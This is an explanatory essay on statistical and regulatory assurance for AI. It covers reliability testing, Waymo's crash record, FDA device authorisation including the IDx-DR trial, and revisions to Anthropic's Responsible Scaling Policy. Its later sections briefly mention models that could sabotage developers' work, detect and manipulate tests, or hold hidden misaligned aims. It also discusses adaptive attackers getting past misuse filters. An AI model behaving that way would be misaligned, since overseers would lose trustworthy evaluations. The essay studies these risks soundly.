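Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial reply to the 1993 papers. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a full description of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. But engineers rarely know enough to justify a full prior. When the test produces few or no failures, the assumptions they invent to fill the gaps can determine the answer.

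The conservative method requires much less from assessors, perhaps only 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. It then uses every prior consistent with that belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the result as a collection of updated distributions, from which the assessor takes the worst value.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company designs its car to be 100 times safer, and has good reason to be 90% sure that it succeeded. It now wants to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the worst case consistent with its belief, the car either just meets the design goal g or, with the remaining 10% probability, is very slightly worse than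 the human rate p. A car that only just fails is the hardest kind to expose. Writing a for the initial 90%, the confidence after n miles without a death is

a(1 − g)^n / [a(1 − g)^n + (1 − a)(1 − p)^n].

This method reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, while the classical formula requires 275 million. But if the company is initially only 10% sure of its design, the method requires 476 million. The reduction in mileage comes entirely from the initial belief, so anyone who doubts the claim will examine the evidence for that belief. The method never supports a claim stricter than the design goal, however far the car drives.

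The conservative calculation also requires far more miles than the classical one once fatal events have occurred. With 43 fatal events, a claim to be 20% safer than human drivers requires about 79 billion miles under the conservative calculation and about 5 billion under the classical one.

### Testing a misuse filter

A company can test the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts get a dangerous answer out of its chat model much more easily than an aircraft maker can test its own failure rates. The threshold is modest, and a computer can run 2,995 attempts in an afternoon. If none succeeds, the formula gives 95% confidence, but the result is weak evidence about what will happen after release.

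The biggest problem is that attackers adapt, so real use soon stops resembling the test. Aircraft software has to handle weather, which varies independently of the software's weaknesses, but people trying to misuse a model search for inputs that make it fail. A filter that blocks all but one in a million of the testers' requests offers little protection against someone who knows the one that gets through.

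The trials are not independent either. Suppose the testers invent 30 tricks and reword each one 100 times, making 3,000 attempts. If all the versions of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 trials. If no trick works, 30 trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the conservative method to trials that may influence one another. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor in a driverless car that, much like a misuse filter, must either allow a proposed action or step in. With even a little doubt about whether the trials were independent, worst-case confidence in the monitor rose at first as the record of correct decisions grew, then fell, eventually to zero. A very long run without errors could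 mean either that the monitor is excellent or that conditions stayed easy throughout, and beyond some point the second explanation becomes hard to rule out.

Finally, companies update models and filters often, and a test of the old version counts towards the new one only as far as there is reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect for cars. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that an update is no worse, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles, and if it is only 80% sure, about 170 million. It is hard to be 99% sure that a retrained language model is no worse, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend.

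Graders also make mistakes. If they miss one dangerous answer in five, the company needs 3,744 attempts in which they find no dangerous answers, instead of 2,995. This error is at least easy to correct for once someone has measured it.

The company can honestly claim only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts like those tested succeed against the version tested.

### Driverless cars

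Driverless taxis are one of the few uses of AI with enough real-world exposure to measure a rate of serious harm. Other road users may be careless, but they seldom try to make the car crash. Human drivers are a natural benchmark, and they crash often enough to allow comparison.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected for human drivers in the same areas. Given that human rate, fewer than a million miles without an injury crash would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars had a lower rate. The reduction was 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and the company's figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

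A rate for deaths alone is harder to establish. Waymo's fleet has only now driven about the 275 million miles that the classical formula requires even if there are no deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate rate for deaths. The miles also span years of software updates, so they do not test one unchanging system.

The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each city but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. On the other hand, the benchmark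 includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive person. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage, using a broader range of crashes and older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars were in 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

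To get these figures, the researchers had to read crash reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies. The study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, or check a promise from one of them to crash less often than human drivers.

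Waymo decides whether each version of its cars is safe enough before releasing it, partly through a safety case. It does not treat its crash record as proof of that, but uses the data afterwards to check whether the decision was sound.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

No major functional safety standard yet sets a maximum failure rate for AI models themselves. The most general document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. The second arrangement avoids much of the testing problem, because engineers can assess a simple shutdown system by the usual methods even when they cannot assess the AI model. This works for a robot arm that must stop when someone comes near, but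 it helps much less with a chat model, because no simple device can recognise a dangerous answer.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report. The testing company Nemko notes that it gives guidance and best practices without mandatory requirements, so a company cannot breach it as it could breach a standard that a contract or regulator makes binding. British Standards still listed the report as current in August 2026. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is to have a part on requirements, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024. The third part, of examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments in April 2026.

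Road vehicles have more specific documents, both of which Salako and Muhammad treated as current in August 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing car standards to AI components. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800 guides manufacturers in arguing convincingly that the remaining risk is reasonable.

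The American standard UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly. It requires the developer to present a safety case and lists what the case must address, but it leaves the developer to choose and defend the acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore conform to UL 4600 while tolerating different crash rates.

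## What reasonable assurance means for medical devices

In the United States, the FDA rather than the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable in a medical device, and for riskier devices it does so before anyone can buy them. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. California legislators later used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in an AI bill, SB 1047.

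### Benefits weighed against risks

Under *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a section of the U.S. Code, the FDA weighs "any probable benefit to health" from a device against "any probable risk of injury or illness", based on the device's intended users and the conditions of use on its label. The same software could therefore meet the standard for adults but not for children, if nobody had tested it on children.

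The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines reasonable assurance in a rule that has hardly changed since. There is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, given adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no "unreasonable risk". A device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population".

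The rule sets no maximum rate of injury and no confidence level. "Reasonable" covers how much risk the FDA will accept and how sure it has to be, and both can vary with the device. The FDA might accept a heart valve that kills 1 in 100 patients during surgery if those patients would otherwise soon die, but it would not accept a thermometer that kills 1 in 100 patients.

Valid scientific evidence ranges from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories by qualified experts. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count in a device's favour, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is doubtful. The manufacturer must ensure that adequate evidence exists and give it to the FDA. If the manufacturer does not, the FDA may place the device in the most strictly regulated class.

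### Approval and clearance

American law divides devices into three classes. For class I, basic rules such as registration and reporting are enough. Class II devices also need "special controls", such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. A device belongs in class III if regulators do not know that these lighter controls would be enough and the device supports life, matters greatly for preventing ill health or may pose an unreasonable risk. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show reasonable assurance with evidence about the device itself.

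Most class II devices that need FDA review take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

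A manufacturer can therefore get clearance without proving from scratch that its device's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that device classes reflect how much control a type of device needs for reasonable assurance, and that an equivalent device goes into the same class as its predicate, under the same controls. The assurance for the new device in effect comes from its predicate. The choice of route also matters in later lawsuits, because approval protects manufacturers from many claims that clearance does not.

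A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, even if its risks are modest. The De Novo route, which the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) sets out, lets the manufacturer ask for class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild disease.

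Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the study behind the decision. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with four hours of training took the pictures for IDx-DR. Professional photographers then took more detailed ones, which three experts at a specialist centre graded without seeing the software's answers. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results.

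The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Each measure had a floor and a higher performance goal, and the results had to rule out a true value at or below the floor. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

| Measure | Floor | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
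|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The published percentages differ slightly from those implied by these raw counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrected for the recruitment of extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, which ensured that the trial had enough cases.

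IDx-DR easily passed the formal test. If its true sensitivity were only 75%, it would detect 173 or more of 198 patients in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such trials. The evidence that it reached the 85% goal is much weaker. Abràmoff and colleagues say it exceeded the goal, and their best estimate was above it, but the confidence interval extends well below 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect 173 or more patients about one time in five. To rule out 85% as firmly as the trial had to rule out 75%, IDx-DR would have needed to detect about 179 patients.

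Missing data could also have changed the result. Forty participants had no expert grading, and if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the goal but above the floor. An almost identical system had scored 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same images as the software. In the clinic, the experts had better images that covered more of the retina.

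The FDA thus authorised a system that had missed about one in eight patients with the disease. The agency's reasons are in its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that IDx-DR misses. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that patients with diabetes should have every year anyway. Many were not having one, and in earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes detected only 33% to 73% of cases. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks.

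The authorisation is binary, since IDx either may or may not sell the system, but it does not guarantee that the system will be right about any particular patient. One missed case does not show that the FDA or the company broke a commitment. The special controls for this type of software require the label to report the software's performance with confidence intervals. They set no minimum sensitivity, so neither the 75% floor nor the 85% goal automatically binds later manufacturers.

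### How the FDA authorises AI devices now

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year, according to PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a vendor's press release. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reports that IDx-DR became a predicate for later devices of its type.

Manufacturers can also get permission in advance for some updates. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion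 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept them in 2022, and the agency reissued its guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage an AI device throughout its life.

These plans partly solve the problem that a test of one version may not apply to the next. They also contain a useful binary promise not to release an update that fails a test the company agreed to beforehand.

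Generative AI, the technology behind chat models, is harder to fit into this system. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. In August 2026, the FDA had published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor policy. It proposes rating risk by how independently the software acts and what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes another proposal, a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a system would be tested on benchmarks before its developer confirmed the results in clinical use.

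The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. This would get useful devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk that the early evidence was wrong. The statute already requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the data it needs for approval.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part risk rating but warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could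 still take months or years.

### The dispute over 510(k)

Critics of 510(k) object that a device can be equivalent to its predicate without either being safe. Some chains of predicates lead back to devices that did not have to pass a premarket review because they were already on sale when the present system began in May 1976. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. A year earlier, DePuy had recalled a metal hip replacement that reached American patients through 510(k) clearance and failed early in many of them.

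The statute also excludes predicates that the FDA took off the market or that a court found to violate certain rules, but it allows those that their manufacturers withdrew voluntarily. A company could therefore base its application on a product that a competitor had recalled for safety reasons.

Performance can also decline from one device to the next, because a trial of ordinary size cannot detect a small difference between two devices. Suppose a retinal scanner detects 87% of cases, and each new model is 3 percentage points worse than the one before. Each might look equivalent to its predicate, but the fifth new model would detect 72%, below the minimum that IDx-DR had to exceed.

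Defenders reply that the FDA can demand clinical data when the technology differs, and can refuse clearance if the data are inadequate. Special controls also apply to every device of a given type, whatever its predicate. A full trial for each modest revision would be expensive and delay improvements, while comparison with a known product makes decisions faster and more predictable.

These replies are convincing for a device whose predicate went through a proper trial, as IDx-DR did, but much weaker when nobody tested the first device in the chain. Regulators could easily limit drift by setting a minimum sensitivity for every device of a type, or by requiring comparison with the original device as well as the latest one.

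Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

### "As far as possible" in Europe

In the European Union, manufacturers declare that their own devices comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and no central agency approves devices as the FDA does. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first check the manufacturer's evidence. National governments designate these bodies, which are usually private companies.

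The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Without this qualification, the requirement could rule out almost any device, since the surest way to avoid a device's risks is not to use it. The risks that remain must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient.

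Suppose a manufacturer can make a retinal scanner detect more disease by lowering the score threshold for reporting a problem. The first reduction catches many more cases and causes few false alarms. Later reductions add hundreds of false alarms for each extra case, and the needless referrals delay treatment for people who need it. The manufacturer does not have to lower the threshold further once doing so would cause more harm than good.

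Unlike the British test from *Edwards*, this definition does not mention money. A 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, warned that the laws then in force did not allow for economic considerations. The present definition seems equally strict, although a manufacturer could argue that a device too expensive for hospitals to buy benefits nobody.

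ISO 14971 sets out how manufacturers decide which residual risks to accept. The manufacturer first sets its own criteria, then lists the ways its device could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It reduces the risks by changing the design if it can, then by adding protections such as alarms, and finally by giving warnings and training. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may consider whether the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one. After the device goes on sale, it must keep collecting information.

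Like UL 4600, the standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. When nobody can estimate the likelihood of a harm, as is common with software, the manufacturer must still list the possible consequences and take them into account.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The FDA could assess IDx-DR because IDx sought authorisation for a single, defined use. The authorisation covers one camera model and adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. By contrast, people use the same chat model to write software, ask about symptoms and draft letters. Without a defined use, it is hard to know which benefits to weigh against which risks, or whom to include in a trial.

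In the IDx-DR trial, researchers could also compare the software's answer for each patient with a trusted answer. Researchers studying whether a chat model helps people make nerve agents cannot let volunteers make one, so they have to use exam questions or harmless practice tasks. They can reasonably disagree about how well these predict real harm. Mistakes with a chat model are also harder to correct. A patient whose disease IDx-DR misses can be screened again the next year, but nobody can take back a working recipe for a nerve agent once the model has provided it.

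AI companies could copy other parts of the system more easily. They can set a pass mark before a test and let an outside firm lock the model and keep the results. But an evaluator hired by a company usually can't stop a release, whereas the FDA can refuse permission to sell a device. Companies can monitor a model after release if it runs on their own servers, but if they publish its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy that the company can't monitor.

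According to Covington, the FDA expects the manufacturer of a medical device built on a general-purpose model to evaluate the finished device. The FDA does not propose to evaluate the model itself. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a file of technical information for manufacturers to cite, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to the model.

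## How AI companies changed the wording of their safety policies

AI companies write their own safety policies and can change them, unlike medical device companies, which cannot change the standards their products have to meet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy and a log of the changes, which together give an unusually full record of how such promises change.

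Anthropic made two separate changes to its safety policy. It moved from promising that its models would pass particular tests to offering an argument that they are safe, and it made its strictest commitments depend on what competitors do. The changes are easy to confuse because both took their present form in the same version of the policy, in February 2026.

### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level matched a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

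Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" meant making models more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

This was a promise to act. Anthropic never guaranteed that its models wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but it did set in advance some of the tests that would trigger the promise. For instance, a model that succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks counted as showing early signs of self-replication.

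Anthropic also promised to test often enough to avoid overshooting a threshold. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and it aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but the next test, at 396 units, would trigger it before the model reached 600.

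The promise about release was stricter. Anthropic would not deploy an ASL-3 model until "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". In red-teaming, experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic stressed that it was promising a result, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy largely disregarded competitors' behaviour. The company assessed the danger of its models relative to a world without other companies' language models, reasoning that a competitor's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling, in which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

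From the start, Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the policy. Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it.

### From preset tests to an affirmative case

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its promises and found several small failures, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's policy, because no available technique could predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk.

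The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, dropped the buffer and the preset tests. Instead, it required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be much too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The new version also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

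Anyone who sees the score on a preset test can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, but someone has to judge whether an affirmative case is convincing. Anthropic gave that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. This made a breach harder to show. However, the new rule was stricter about unclear results, which now led to more safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it had not. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 after unclear results.

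The standard for release also became less absolute. The 2023 policy required red-teaming to find no risk of catastrophe, while version 2.2 required it to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly helped them cause catastrophic harm. Under that wording, one dangerous answer does not show that the safeguards fail the standard. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it had not tried to set pass-fail criteria.

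These changes left the promise to stop in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarises the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment is worded as firmly as in 2023, although the policy gives no number for "acceptable". Under version 2.2, Anthropic "will pause training" of a model as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place.

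In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew this less prominent promise in March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that capability thresholds do not come in neat groups. Two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

The second version also widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The exception appeared only in a footnote, although it covered far more than a rogue state in an emergency.

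### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced almost all of the previous policy. It dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind. For each capability threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it recommends that every leading developer do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

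The recommendations ask each developer for a "strong argument" about risk. At the lowest threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It makes a similar reservation about models that might sabotage their developers' work, because such models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

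These reservations are reasonable, but Anthropic had not guaranteed safety in 2023 either. It had promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and it could have kept that promise while admitting that safeguards sometimes fail.

Version 3.0 also removed a requirement that was close to taking effect. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an affirmative case for how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, once that model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and turned the required case into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic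 did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised.

Four smaller updates followed between April and July. The last, version 3.4, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | When Anthropic must stop | Main evidence | Effect of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Safeguards are not ready for the model's level | Preset tests with a buffer, then red-teaming | None, except in an extreme emergency |
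| 2.2 (May 2025) | Required security is not in place | An affirmative case | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a dangerous rival lacks them |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Published reports on risk | They determine whether Anthropic has a duty to delay |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the new language in use. It claims that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

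Such statements tell the public more than a promise does, but it is hard to show that Anthropic got one wrong. The "very unlikely" rating rests on four supporting claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them makes sense if they rest on separate evidence. As with redundant software, the combination is much weaker if one flaw could undermine all four. A model's ability to detect when it is being tested might be such a flaw, and the report lists this possibility among its limitations.

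### The promises that remain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains binary promises, most of them about publishing and procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to show the full text of each one to at least 200 employees. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. It also promises to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are now, whatever competitors do.

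Outsiders can check the publication dates without Anthropic's help, but the 30-day promise is harder to check because the 30 days begin only when the company reaches its own conclusion.

Two promises to delay development and deployment also remain, but both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

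The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

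The second duty lapses if even one of those competitors is careless, or too secretive for anyone to know whether it is, and the first lapses if the race is close. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably when a delay would be hardest and could matter most. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

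Anthropic has also changed what "highly capable" means. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic had good reason to clarify an ambiguous phrase, but each revision changed when it would have to delay and left the promise to delay unchanged.

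Anthropic's safety goals combine a deadline with a statement of confidence. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reproduces a February goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. By its own assessment, it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. Readers knew in advance that the project might fail, but the target and date were still specific. However, Anthropic describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments, so missing one would not breach the policy.

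### Why Anthropic changed the policy

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, in which the best choice for one company depends on what the others do. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

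In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the whole industry. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

Anthropic's second reason is that the science of testing is not ready. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds when it released version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

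Any single company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to achieve. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, cites incentives as a further reason for the change. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a motive not to declare the threshold crossed. That could mislead the public about the danger.

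These reasons support different changes. Poor measurement is a reason to replace a fixed test with an argument, while collective action is a reason to make a promise conditional on what competitors do. A company could make either change without the other. Anthropic could have promised not to release a highly capable model without a strong argument for its safety, whatever anyone else did, which would have been close to version 2.2 without its footnote. A company could also promise to keep a measured failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for as long as its rivals did the same.

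The new policy creates a similar incentive problem, which weakens the argument from incentives. Anthropic still decides whether to declare a model "highly capable", and that declaration can still trigger a delay or an outside review. The stakes are lower because the declaration does not lead to a pause in most situations. But a company that wanted to avoid a delay could now also underestimate its lead or emphasise how careless its competitors are.

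### The dispute over the old commitment

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, worrying that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a visible breach and drawn public scrutiny. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem. It would not have the same effect if Anthropic published a report admitting that the risks are too high but justifying a release anyway.

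After closer study, they became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper but use the footnote to escape it, or drop it, explain why and publish more about its risks. The second option would tempt the company to claim its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice.

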